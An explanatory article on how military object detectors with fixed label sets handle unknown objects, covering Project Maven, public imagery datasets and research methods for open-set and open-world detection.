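# Fixed label sets and unknown objects in military object classifiers

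## What an object detector reports and what its label set decides

An object detector is software that finds objects in an image and labels them. Armed forces run detectors on drone video and satellite pictures, largely because they collect far more footage than people can watch. Developers first choose the detector's label set, a list of classes such as tank, truck and person. They then train the detector on images in which people have drawn a box around each example of a class and labeled it. The label set stays fixed until someone retrains the detector, and the detector has no label for anything outside it.

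Many objects fall outside a detector's label set, such as a vehicle that entered service last month, a farm machine or a homemade trailer. How the detector handles these objects depends on the steps it uses to turn pixels into a report. Militaries have published little about how their fielded detectors work, so the public account of these steps comes mostly from civilian research.

### From the camera to the analyst's screen

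Suppose a drone films a road, and one frame shows a pickup truck, a man on foot and a small tracked robot hauling supplies. The detector's label set has three classes: tank, truck and person.

The detector first picks out candidate regions, rectangles that might hold an object. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (Miller, Nicholson and colleagues, 2017), a paper on detectors for mobile robots, describes how this step changed. R-CNN, an early neural-network detector, cropped each region out of the image and passed it to a classifier. Faster R-CNN moved the search for regions inside the network, and a later design, SSD, merged the search with the classification. Each detection consists of a box's coordinates and a score for each class.

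The detector gives a score to each known class, meaning each class in the label set that has labelled training examples, and usually to background as well. Background is everything in a training image without a label, and the detector learns to ignore it. A standard formula, softmax, makes the scores add up to one. In an invented example, the pickup might get 0.91 for truck, 0.04 for tank, 0.01 for person and 0.04 for background. The detector reports the class with the highest score, along with that score, which is called the confidence score. People often read it as a probability.

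The software then drops every box that scores below a threshold someone has set, say 0.5. Raising the threshold removes more false boxes but also loses more real objects. The remaining boxes appear on the video with their class names, and sometimes on a map too. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes this last step in the early combat trials of Project Maven, the programme the Pentagon started in 2017 to run AI on drone footage. The team paired its detector with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that works out an object's coordinates and displays its location.

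The list of scores has no entry for the tracked robot. Suppose the detector gives it 0.62 for tank, 0.20 for truck, 0.03 for person and 0.15 for background. With a threshold of 0.5, the analyst sees a box marked "tank". If the threshold is raised to 0.7, the box disappears and the analyst gets no hint that anything is there. No threshold can produce the correct label, because the label set doesn't include it.

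### The boxes in the Maven Smart System

Much of the US military now views detector output in the Maven Smart System (MSS), a platform from the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, distinguishes the platform from the detectors. Project Maven is the wider programme, which includes automatic target recognition (ATR), the military term for software that detects and classifies targets in sensor data. MSS displays the results of Maven's ATR beside many other feeds. Computer-vision models find and label potential targets in live drone or satellite video, and each one appears in a yellow box. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* adds that blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.

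People validate the labels in the same interface, where they can also compare weapons for a target and order the strike. Probasco, whose team attended a development exercise in 2023, describes a similar sequence in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). MSS highlights images for intelligence analysts, then supports the people who choose targets, the units that fire and the analysts who examine the damage.

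*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's count of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Another official told the same conference that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax, says the software identifies targets such as military vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles. It also reports Palantir's position that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Neither the story nor CSIS gives the label set or the thresholds, and without them an outsider can't work out what the detectors leave unreported.

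Published accuracy figures for Maven in the field are old and hard to reconcile. Trajectory Magazine, citing Defense One, put accuracy at about 80 percent for people, vehicles and building types a week into the combat trials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that more than half of the early drone-video detections were incorrect. The two figures may measure different things. The share of incorrect detections also doesn't show how many objects the detector failed to draw a box around.

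Human review does not close that gap. *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (2022) describes the original plan for Maven, in which the AI would make a first pass over the video so that analysts could spend more time confirming highlighted findings and less time discovering things themselves. A reviewer can correct a wrong name because the box draws attention to the object. But an object without a box never enters the queue, so the analyst will find it only by going back to the raw video, which is the work the first pass was supposed to reduce.

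This is inferred from how the work is done, not measured, and people who watch everything also miss things. Kraus recounts a live raid in which the algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. He also quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the software ("Accept. Accept. Accept."), a pace that leaves little time to search the rest of the frame.

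### Known classes and two kinds of unknown

A detector like the one on the imagined road contains a closed-set classifier, which must answer with one of its known classes or, in a detector, dismiss the region as background. An unknown object is one that belongs to no class in the label set, so whether an object is unknown depends on how broadly the developers drew the classes. Miller and colleagues tested detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and counted rocking chairs, swivel chairs and armchairs as the COCO class "chair". Similarly, a new model of army truck is a known object for a detector with the class "truck", but would be unknown for one whose classes are individual models.

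Researchers divide classes further by what the training data contained:

- **Known classes** have labelled positive examples. Tanks are a known class if annotators drew boxes around tanks.
- **Known unknowns** appear in training only as negatives, examples of what not to report. Boulders, sheds and haystacks in the training frames are typical.
- **Unknown unknowns** appear nowhere in training. The tracked robot is one if an army fielded it after the developers had gathered their images.

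Miller and colleagues argue that developers can train a detector to tell known classes from known unknowns, but cannot train it to pick out unknown unknowns, because they have no examples of them. In *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, a survey of mostly civilian work, Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) add a fourth group for classes with no training images but some other information, such as a description in words. A missile launcher that analysts have read about but never photographed would belong to this group.

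The survey also gives a measure of how incomplete a label set is, called openness:

O = 1 − √(2K / (K + T))

K is the number of classes in training, and T is the number of classes that turn up in use, including the K known ones. If nothing new turns up, T equals K and the openness is 0. For a detector with 38 classes, the length of Maven's first list, in a place with 76 kinds of object, the openness is about 0.18. Researchers can calculate openness for a test because they choose which classes it includes, but a unit in the field cannot, because it does not know T. The formula also gives every missing class the same weight, whether it is a wheelbarrow or an air-defence radar.

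### A new class or a new look

People often mix up the names of two research fields that deal with unfamiliar inputs. Open-set recognition means classifying known classes correctly and rejecting inputs that belong to none of them, which means answering "unknown". Out-of-distribution detection means flagging inputs that differ from the training data, whether or not their class is new.

Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection can treat a snow-covered tank differently. If the training images show tanks only in summer, the snow-covered tank has a changed appearance, meaning it is a known class in a form, setting or view absent from the training data. Open-set recognition should still return "tank". An out-of-distribution detector may flag the image, and would be right to do so by the definition above. For the tracked robot, open-set recognition should return "unknown" and the out-of-distribution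 detector should flag the image.

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe this in terms of probability, where X is the input and Y is its class. In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. The images look different, but the correct label for any given image stays the same. Their example is a dog in a raincoat. In semantic shift, P(Y|X) changes, as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs is shown a fox.

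The two are harder to separate in practice because, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a shift in the classes naturally triggers a shift in the inputs. A method that measures only how unusual an image is will therefore respond to both the robot and the snow.

Specialists disagree about how open-set recognition differs from out-of-distribution detection. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, propose that open-set recognition deals with semantic shift and out-of-distribution detection with covariate shift. Yang and colleagues hold that both fields solve the same problem, detecting new classes, but that out-of-distribution detection covers a wider range of tasks and solutions. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) defines its field narrowly as detecting whether a class is new, which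 excludes model uncertainty and low-level changes to the image. The dispute matters less for the choice of method than one might expect, because when Wang and colleagues ran methods from each field on the other's civilian image tests, those that did well at one task tended to do well at the other.

The distinction still matters to a military user because the right response differs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark of civilian images, describes the ideal system as one that copes with changed appearance and also identifies new classes. These aims conflict. A detector that rejects every odd-looking input will reject snowy tanks, and one tolerant enough to accept them all may accept the robot too.

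An ordinary confidence threshold rejects low-confidence inputs, but Geng and colleagues explain that a classifier using one is still designed on the assumption that every input belongs to a known class, so this is not open-set recognition. The threshold is meant for ambiguous inputs, such as a blurred vehicle that could be a tank or a truck. An unknown object may still score above it.

### Ignored, misnamed or without a class

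The first possible outcome for an unknown object is that the detector ignores it, because either the background score is highest or no known class reaches the threshold. Ordinary test scores do not count these misses. The usual measure of missed objects is recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, and Miller and colleagues follow the common practice of counting only objects of known classes. Their separate measure for unknown objects counts those labelled as a known class, so a detector that ignored every unknown object would get a perfect score. This scoring is reasonable for a robot looking for chairs, but much less so for an analyst looking for any equipment the enemy has brought.

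In the second outcome, the detector gives the unknown object the name of a known class. Miller and colleagues ran an unmodified SSD detector on computer-generated indoor scenes with 182 kinds of object, 100 of them unknown to the detector. At the threshold that best balanced false and missed detections, it labelled unknown objects as known classes 18,331 times. The scenes were synthetic and the detector is old, so this result can't be used to estimate error rates in a military system, but it does show that the error can be routine. This error at least leaves a box on the screen, which a reviewer can question.

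The third outcome involves no unknown object. The matter of interest may be a tactic, a routine or a gathering, and a label set made of objects has no class for it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists directing analysts to "abnormal or significant activity" among Maven's achievements, without explaining how. Bounding boxes alone cannot identify such activity. A faultless detector with the classes person and truck could report forty people and six trucks both for a funeral and for a militia assembling.

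## How military label sets are chosen

Before a detector is trained, someone has to choose which classes of object it will report. The list might include people and trucks but not trailers. Armed forces publish little about how they choose, but an American list from 2017, a commercial model and several public datasets show most of the criteria. A class has to be something commanders want found, visible to the sensor, common enough to supply training examples, and distinct enough for annotators to label consistently at an affordable price.

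### Project Maven's 38 classes

The needs of a particular war shaped Project Maven's first label set. *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, a 2017 Defense Department news story, describes the team's immediate focus as 38 classes of objects that the department needed to detect, especially in the fight against the Islamic State (ISIS). The story doesn't name the classes. There was no obvious reason to include naval radars, for example, in a list made for that fight. Objects that nobody asks for don't get labelled examples, so the classifier has no class for them.

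The available cameras further limited the choice of labels. Maven started with video from the ScanEagle, Gray Eagle and Reaper drones, which produce images roughly like those on Google Earth, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A detector can learn the outline of a truck from such video, but it can't learn to identify cargo covered by a tarpaulin.

Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the project, described the labelling as inherently governmental work. Analysts and engineers went through the department's data, and a commercial labelling company provided services on the department's unclassified and classified networks. Adding a class at a commander's request therefore required people with access to the footage to find examples of the object and draw boxes around them.

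The figure of 38 classes describes Maven in 2017, and today's list may be much longer or shorter. No newer count has been found. NGA mentions "millions of data labels", but this appears to count labelled examples, not classes. According to GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*, NGA's director has said that the number of models has grown "significantly" since the agency took over, but the extra models could cover the same classes in other kinds of imagery.

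### What the sensor can resolve

*xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes a public dataset of satellite images in which each pixel covers 0.3 metres of ground. At that resolution, an object 3 metres long spans 10 pixels and a person seen from above would span about two. The dataset has no class for people.

A detector can fail to learn a class even when the objects cover enough pixels. When Lam and colleagues trained SSD detectors on xView, the average precision for "pickup truck" was below 1 percent in all three of their experiments, despite over a thousand examples. Average precision combines how many of the detections are correct with how many of the real objects the detector finds. Passenger and cargo planes scored above 60 percent. Planes are large and usually stand on plain runways, whereas a pickup from above looks much like a car or any other small truck.

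Other classes depend on what people do in a place, which an overhead image shows only indirectly. *Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017) describes models trained to sort satellite images by the purpose of a building or piece of land. The models that used the images had F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) above 0.9 for solar farms but only about 0.2 for office buildings. An algorithm that Lockheed Martin entered in a contest on the same data confused shipyards and ports 56 percent of the time (C4ISRNET, *Differentiating a port from a shipyard is a new kind of problem*, 2018). Mark Pritt, who led the team, said people tell the two apart by subtle signs, such as a ship in dry dock or a certain type of crane. A commander who asks for "headquarters" as a class will run into the same problem, since a headquarters can occupy an ordinary office building.

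### Finding and labelling the examples

Christie and colleagues wanted between 50 and 100 categories. They searched for candidates in sources such as OpenStreetMap, a map made by volunteers, and a NATO dictionary of geographic features. Before annotation, they relied heavily on maps to find places where they were confident that each category existed. Flooded roads were among the hardest to collect because maps rarely record when a road was under water. Barns came mostly from Europe, where OpenStreetMap had most of its barn tags. *GeoAI in resource-constrained environments* (2024) criticises the finished list for emphasising industrial features and leaving out small-scale farming.

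Images of enemy equipment are harder to collect than images of civilian objects such as barns, and a few of each type are not enough. In synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can image the ground at night and through cloud, the same vehicle looks different from a steeper angle. Shaya (2026) measured this effect in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, using 40 types of civilian vehicle and a fixed number of training images. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Covering 40 types at four angles requires 160 sets of images, and varying the scenery would require more.

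Annotators then have to tell the classes apart. On xView, each annotator handled one general category, such as trucks, and used the parent class, "truck", when unsure of a finer class such as "cargo truck". Experts labelled a sample of the images, and a batch passed if at least 75 percent of the annotators' boxes matched the experts' and at least 95 percent of the experts' boxes were included. Up to a quarter of the checked boxes in an accepted batch could therefore disagree with the experts' labels.

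Radar images make this harder because different types of military vehicle look very similar to radar from above, as *Towards SAR Automatic Target Recognition MultiCategory SAR Image Classification* (2024) notes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) worked around this problem in *ATRNet-STAR*, the source of the 40 vehicle types in Shaya's tests. They labelled their vehicles from ordinary photographs and from records of where they had placed each one, but nobody has such records for an enemy's vehicles.

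All of this takes time and money. Liu and colleagues spent a year and a half on the programme and hired a company in Beijing to collect and annotate the data. Christie and colleagues needed 642 people and about 2,800 hours to label only a few clear examples in each image.

Defense One (2024) reported that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling, and that its director called the request to industry the largest of its kind in the US government. NGA gave the contract to a start-up, Enabled Intelligence, for up to seven years. Breaking Defense describes the labels as a foundation for Maven in particular. Even with a budget of that size, NGA has to choose between adding classes and collecting more examples of the existing ones.

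### The public datasets behind the research

Researchers without access to Maven's data mostly publish results on public datasets, each with its own label set. Liu and colleagues report that more than half of studies on recognising targets in SAR images still use MSTAR, a US military collection from the 1990s.

| Dataset | Imagery | Label set | Military classes | Civilian classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
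| MSTAR (1990s) | Radar on an aircraft | 10 vehicle types in common use | T62 and T72 tanks; BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60 and BTR70 armoured vehicles; 2S1 howitzer; ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun; ZIL131 truck | D7 bulldozer, which civilians also use |
| Functional Map of the World (2017) | Satellite images, often several of the same place | 62 categories plus "false detection" | "Military facility" | Hospitals, educational institutions, places of worship, ports, crop fields and many others |
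| xView (2018) | Satellite images | 60 classes, including 7 general parent classes | None by name, though "helicopter" and "aircraft hangar" could be either | Cars, trucks, railway vehicles, ships, cranes, excavators, buildings |
| ATRNet-STAR (2025) | Radar on a drone | 40 vehicle types, with bystander vehicles labelled "other" | None | 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks, 4 special vehicles |

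MSTAR is the only one of the four with named models of military vehicle, and nine of its ten usual types are Soviet designs. The full collection has fifteen targets, according to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026). Some researchers use fewer than ten types. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) describes a test with only the BMP2, BTR70 and T72. A BRDM2 is a known object for a classifier trained on the usual ten types but an unknown object for one trained on those three.

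Modern networks name the right vehicle about 99 percent of the time on MSTAR's standard test. The test images show the same ten types as the training images, with the radar angled down at 15 degrees instead of 17, so the score doesn't measure how a network would handle an eleventh type. The score also doesn't prove that the network recognises the vehicle itself, because the surrounding ground is enough to identify most vehicles. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained and tested a network on the narrow border that was left. It named the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance.

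Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR, with more vehicle types and five kinds of scene. As with MSTAR, a network can often identify the vehicle from the rest of the image. Shaya's network reached 63.3 percent accuracy with the vehicle blanked out, compared with 2.5 percent by chance. The published total of 194,324 images counts each image twice, because the dataset stores every image in two coordinate systems.

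xView's label set is civilian, although staff from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and the Pentagon's innovation unit helped to build it. It has no class for a tank, a missile launcher or a warship. Experiments on xView can show how well a detector separates dump trucks from cement mixers in real satellite images, but they are indirect evidence about missile launchers. They are better evidence of what the sensor can resolve than of how an army's equipment will look.

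### Coarse and fine classes

If an army fields a new missile launcher built on a truck chassis, a detector with the single class "vehicle" may well put a box around it, because the launcher has wheels and a cab and is roughly the right size. The label is correct but gives the analyst very little information.

A detector whose classes are individual launcher models has no correct label for the new launcher. The launcher is a near unknown for this detector, meaning an unknown object that closely resembles a known class. The detector may label it as the older model it most resembles, and an analyst who believes the label will assume the wrong range and missiles. If no class scores above the threshold, the detector draws no box around the launcher.

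A label list can be coarse. In July 2026, Microsoft's *FMV Grounding*, the product page for an experimental detector for drone video and other overhead images, listed six classes: person, vehicle, bike, aircraft, ship and maritime objects. Users can type a text prompt, but only to limit the search to some of these classes. Microsoft says the detector ignores objects outside them "by design". The new launcher would count as a vehicle, while a trench or a radar mast would have no class. On the page, Microsoft suggests uses such as port monitoring and border surveillance but names no armed force that has fielded the model.

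NGA also buys detections in coarse classes. Taylor (2025) reports in *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* on a contract to detect objects such as aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars at many sites worldwide.

Coarse classes such as "vehicle" leave analysts with more work. In a town, the detector draws a box around every delivery van and ambulance as well as a launcher, and someone has to look at each one. The detector can also miss the launcher altogether, because it was trained on particular vehicles and may give a low score to one with an unusual shape.

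A hierarchy of labels could allow both broad and specific answers, but the list has to be built for this. Liu and colleagues sort their vehicles into 4 classes, 21 subclasses and 40 types, so a system could in principle label a vehicle "truck" when it can't determine the type. In xView, the parent class "truck" is itself one of the 60 classes, and a detector that picks the highest score treats it as an alternative to "cargo truck" instead of a group that includes it. Annotators also used "truck" for the trucks they couldn't identify, so its examples tend to be less clear. A sharp image of an unfamiliar truck therefore doesn't fit naturally into any class on such a list.

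However fine a label set is, its classes can still be divided further. MSTAR includes three variants each of the BMP2 and the T72, which differ in details such as side skirts, but the usual label set groups each vehicle's variants into one class.

### What an "other" class can and cannot do

Developers can also add a class for anything that doesn't fit the others. In the Functional Map of the World dataset, the images come with boxes already marked, and a model only has to classify what each box contains. The "false detection" class covers anything outside the other 62 categories. *Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning* (2020) explains that this class is included because, in a working system, the step that finds objects can produce many false detections, and the step that classifies them has to allow for this.

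Liu and colleagues used "other" for vehicles that happened to be in the scene when they collected their images. A detector trained to report that label could show an analyst a box marked "other vehicle", which would at least give the analyst a reason to look closer. Systems normally discard false detections, so a new launcher classified as a false detection would disappear from the screen.

Both labels work best for kinds of objects that annotators have already marked "other", such as farm tractors. A tracked supply robot may resemble none of these examples and still score highest for "tank". Adding more varied examples helps only with the kinds of objects they include.

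A good test score for such a class can also be misleading. Christie and colleagues tested a model that received only details such as the location, the time and the size of the box, with no images. It scored 0.599 for "false detection", against an average of 0.193 for the other categories. These boxes are evidently recognisable partly because of how the dataset's builders chose them, which wouldn't help a classifier recognise an unknown object in the field.

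### The case for a closed list

Microsoft argues that this limit is an advantage because intelligence work needs detectors tuned to a fixed list that suits the mission, and ignoring everything else keeps the output "focused and auditable". A fixed list does have considerable practical advantages. Everyone who uses the detector knows in advance which labels can appear, so a unit can train its analysts on them and write a procedure for each. The software that receives the detections, such as a map or a targeting tool, also needs a known set of categories.

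A closed list is much easier to test than an instruction like "report anything unusual". Testers can gather images of every class on the list, measure how often the detector finds and names each one, and withhold the classes that do badly, such as xView's pickup trucks. To test the open-ended instruction, they would first have to agree on what counts as unusual.

NGA has started a programme to accredit computer-vision models, and its director told GovCIO Media that the programme should hold everyone to the same standards for things like accuracy and location errors. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) describes a 90-day process open to companies. After a mistake, an investigator can compare the label with the image, the class's written definition and the training examples.

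Analysts also have fewer irrelevant boxes to clear. xView's annotators labelled about a million objects in 1,400 square kilometres, or roughly 700 per square kilometre, and most were buildings and small cars. An analyst looking for launchers needs almost none of them.

These advantages apply to the classes on the list. Users know the possible labels but can't predict which one an unknown object will receive. Microsoft reports an average recall of 83.43 percent on its own test set, but recall counts only known classes, so ignoring a radar mast doesn't lower it. An analyst who wants radar masts reported has to wait for developers to gather examples and retrain the detector.

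## How training teaches a detector to ignore unlabelled objects

A rocket launcher can be missing from the label set and still appear in the training images. Suppose annotators are labelling drone video of a road for a detector with the classes tank, truck and person. They draw boxes around the trucks but not around a launcher parked nearby, because it has no class. Standard training then treats the launcher like the grass around it, and the detector learns to give both a low score.

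### One training update

A detector learns through many small updates to its weights, the numbers that determine its output. In each update, the network scores regions of a training image, and a formula called the loss measures how far those scores are from the labels. The training software then changes the weights to lower the loss.

Faster R-CNN, the detector that most researchers on this problem start from, works in two stages. It first scores each candidate region as object or not object, and then sorts the best candidates into classes. *Faster R-CNN* (2015) gives the rules for training the first stage. The software compares every candidate box with the annotators' boxes by intersection over union (IoU):

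IoU = area where the two boxes overlap / total area that the two boxes cover

If a labelled truck's box is 40 pixels long and 20 high, a candidate box of the same size shifted 5 pixels lengthwise overlaps it by 700 square pixels. Together the two boxes cover 900 square pixels, so the IoU is 0.78. A shift of 10 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.6.

A candidate becomes a positive example if its IoU with a labelled box is above 0.7. The best-fitting candidate for each labelled box also counts as positive, even if its IoU is lower than that. A candidate becomes a negative example if its IoU is below 0.3 with every labelled box. The remaining candidates do not affect the update.

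The rule depends only on a candidate box's overlap with labelled objects, not on what is inside the box. A box that fits the launcher perfectly has an IoU of 0 with every labelled truck, so it becomes a negative.

The loss for each candidate is the binary cross-entropy, where p is the network's score for "object" and y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative:

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

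If the network gives the unlabelled launcher a score of 0.8, the loss is −ln(0.2), or about 1.61. The same score would give a loss of −ln(0.8), or about 0.22, if an annotator had drawn a box around the launcher. A patch of grass with a score of 0.05 gives a loss of about 0.05.

The size of the correction depends on the slope of the loss. The slope with respect to the network's raw output, before the software converts it to a score between 0 and 1, is p − y. This is 0.8 for the launcher and 0.05 for the grass, so the update pushes the launcher's score down 16 times as hard as the grass's. The correction therefore gets stronger as the network gets better at recognising the launcher as an object.

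In the second stage, a region typically counts as background if its IoU with every labelled box is below 0.5, so an unlabelled launcher that gets through the first stage becomes a background example there too.

One update doesn't eliminate the detector's response to the launcher, partly because the network uses the same weights for every region. The labelled trucks also have wheels and cabs, so training on them raises the score for such features, while training on the unlabelled launcher lowers it. How far the launcher's score falls should depend on how often launchers appear in the training images and how much they look like trucks.

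### Watching the suppression happen

Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, measured this effect on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 labelled classes. They removed 10 percent of the boxes at random and trained a Faster R-CNN on the rest. Each time training reached an image, they checked which objects the detector could find just before and just after the update.

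After the update, the detector was more likely to find labelled objects and less likely to find unlabelled ones. In one photograph where only a sofa was labelled, it repeatedly found two monitors and a chair, then stopped detecting them after training on that photograph. It still got better at finding unlabelled objects overall during the first five passes through the data, because it kept relearning them from labelled examples in other images.

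The monitors and the chair belonged to known classes, so the detector was trained on plenty of labelled examples elsewhere that helped bring their scores back up. A launcher that no annotator ever labels would have no such examples, so only its resemblance to known classes could raise its score.

The experiment also applies to known objects that annotators overlook. An xView batch could pass inspection with 5 percent of the experts' boxes missing, and a detector trained on it would treat those objects as background. Yang, Liang and Carin found that, for the same number of labelled objects, a detector did better when trained on fewer, thoroughly labelled images than on more, partly labelled ones.

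They also proposed a different loss, which treats regions without a box as unlabelled instead of negative. It replaces the penalty on negatives with:

max{0, U − πP}

The loss in effect allows for some of the unlabelled regions being objects by subtracting πP from U. U is the average penalty for scoring unlabelled regions as objects, P is the average penalty the labelled objects would incur if they were treated as negatives, and π is the estimated share of candidates that contain objects. If U is 0.20, P is 1.61 and π is 0.1, the penalty falls from 0.20 to about 0.04.

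On Visual Genome, a dataset with many missing labels, this raised average precision from 17.4 to 19.9 percent. That score covers only known classes, so it doesn't show whether the method would also detect a launcher.

### Present but unlabelled, or never seen

The tracked robot from the imagined road was never in the training images, so no training update lowered its score. The detector may still miss the robot, but only because it doesn't look enough like the known classes.

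In section 1's terms the launcher is a "known unknown", which is rather misleading, since the developers may not know that it is there.

Image classification largely avoids this problem. A classifier's training image usually has one label for the whole picture, so developers who leave launchers out of the label set don't include pictures of them. A detector trains on whole scenes. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2022) explains that known and unknown objects can share an image, so unknown objects also enter the training set without labels. The detector also has a background class, which it easily confuses with unknown objects. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason methods for open-set image classification don't carry over easily to detection.

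Military footage probably contains many unlabelled objects, because developers collect it in the places where the equipment they care about operates. No public source shows how the developers of Maven's detectors handled unlabelled regions. If they trained a standard detector on the 38 classes of 2017, everything else in the labelled frames served as a negative example.

### Attempts to undo it

Researchers usually test fixes for this problem by withholding labels. They train a detector on COCO images with boxes for only 20 of the 80 classes, then measure how many objects from the other 60 it can locate, without requiring it to name them. Objects from those 60 classes still appear in the training images, so standard training teaches the detector to ignore them.

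Merging all the known classes into one class called "object" gives class-agnostic proposals, which are boxes without class names, but it leaves the negatives unchanged. The launcher still has no box, so training still treats it as background. In *Class-agnostic Object Detection*, Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues went further and tried to make the detector rely on features common to all objects. They trained a second network to guess an object's class from the detector's internal features, and penalised the detector when the guess was right. Their best version, trained on 17 classes and allowed 1,000 boxes per image, found about 41 percent of large objects from the 60 unseen classes but only 3 percent of small ones.

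In *Learning Open-World Object Proposals without Learning to Classify*, Kim, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced the Object Localization Network (OLN), which predicts how well a candidate box fits a labelled object instead of classifying the box as object or background. The fit score is trained on candidates that overlap a labelled box by more than 0.3, without deliberately sampling any background, so an unlabelled launcher standing apart from the labelled trucks is never used as a negative example. With 100 boxes per image, OLN's recall on held-out classes was 7.3 points higher than Faster R-CNN's.

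The false negatives explain only part of that difference. Kim and colleagues also trained a Faster R-CNN that never drew its negatives from regions containing held-out objects. On a measure that combines recall at different numbers of boxes, OLN beat the ordinary Faster R-CNN by 4.9 points and this filtered one by 3.0, so protecting the held-out objects from suppression gained about 1.9 points. Much of the remaining gap presumably comes from the classifier learning what the labelled classes look like instead of what objects look like in general. OLN doesn't completely escape this problem because it still learns only from labelled classes, as *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2022) points out.

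In *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World*, Saito, Hu and colleagues (2021) changed the training images by cutting out the labelled objects and pasting them onto a plain background. They made the background by enlarging a patch one eighth of the original image's width and height. A patch that small is unlikely to include a recognisable unlabelled object, so nearly everything without a box is background. Training on these artificial images alone gave a recall of only 4.3 percent on held-out classes. The full method also used real images, but only to learn the outlines of labelled objects, which doesn't require treating any boxes as background.

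Recall on held-out classes rose from 10.9 percent with a standard detector to 30.8 percent with the new method. A stronger baseline, which took its negatives mostly from inside labelled boxes, reached 18.0 percent. The gain varied greatly by class. The standard detector already had a recall of 78.6 percent on bears, probably because the 20 known classes include similar animals, and the new method didn't improve on that. For donuts, recall rose from 1.2 to 15.7 percent. If the same pattern holds for military equipment, a detector would be less likely to suppress an unlabelled launcher built on a truck chassis than an unlabelled radar mast.

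A newer method restores some negatives. Singh, Jones and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background* that OLN wastes useful information by ignoring the background. Their detector, BOWL, first finds patches that recur across many images, such as sky, grass, concrete and brick, and keeps 1,000 examples. During training, a candidate box becomes a negative only if it closely resembles one of these examples, so a launcher that looks like none of them does not become a negative.

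Singh and colleagues compared BOWL with earlier detectors. One of them, GGN, from *Open-World Instance Segmentation* (2022), adds boxes drawn by a model that predicts which pixels belong together. The "oracle" in the last row is a detector that also had labels for the held-out classes. The figures are recall with 100 boxes per image, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Detector | Treatment of unlabelled regions in training | Recall on held-out classes (%) | Recall on small held-out objects (%) |
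|---|---|---|---|
| Class-agnostic Faster R-CNN | Negatives | 27.3 | 10.8 |
| GGN | Some get automatically drawn boxes | 31.5 | 11.8 |
| OLN | Ignored | 33.2 | 18.7 |
| BOWL | Negatives only if they resemble common background | 37.5 | 20.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, "oracle" | Held-out objects have labels | 52.6 | 37.1 |

BOWL closes about 40 percent of the gap between the class-agnostic Faster R-CNN and the oracle. Its lead over OLN shrinks when the detector is trained on more classes. In a test with 80 known classes and 1,123 others, BOWL scored 28.3 percent and OLN 27.4. On small objects, even BOWL reaches little more than half of the oracle's recall. The small-object results matter most for overhead imagery, in which a vehicle may cover only 10 or 20 pixels.

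These results all come from everyday photographs, and it isn't clear that BOWL's way of finding background would work on aerial images. Rows of similar parked vehicles could also produce common patches, and camouflage netting is designed to look like common background. The recall figures also don't reflect false boxes. A detector allowed 100 boxes per image can put many of them where there is no object, and an analyst would have to rule out each one.

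### Aircraft in radar images

The closest published test on a military type of sensor used synthetic aperture radar. In *OSAD*, Xiao, Li and Wang (2024) collected 57 large images from China's GF-3 satellite. The images show eight types of aircraft, identified only by letter. Five types were known classes, with 830 labelled aircraft for training, and the other three were unknown.

A plain Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 94 to 97 percent across the known types and 0 on the unknown ones. It has no "unknown" label, so it would score 0 even if it drew a box around every unknown aircraft. In the example images it missed many of them. It also labelled between 35 and 108 unknown aircraft as known types, depending on the test.

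Xiao and colleagues' own detector, OSAD, scores how well a box fits, as OLN does. During training, it treats high-scoring boxes that don't overlap any labelled aircraft as possible unknown objects. It also compares each detection with a typical example of every known type, and labels it "unknown" if none is close enough. OSAD kept its precision on the known types, but its average precision on the unknown ones was only 6.5 to 18.4 percent.

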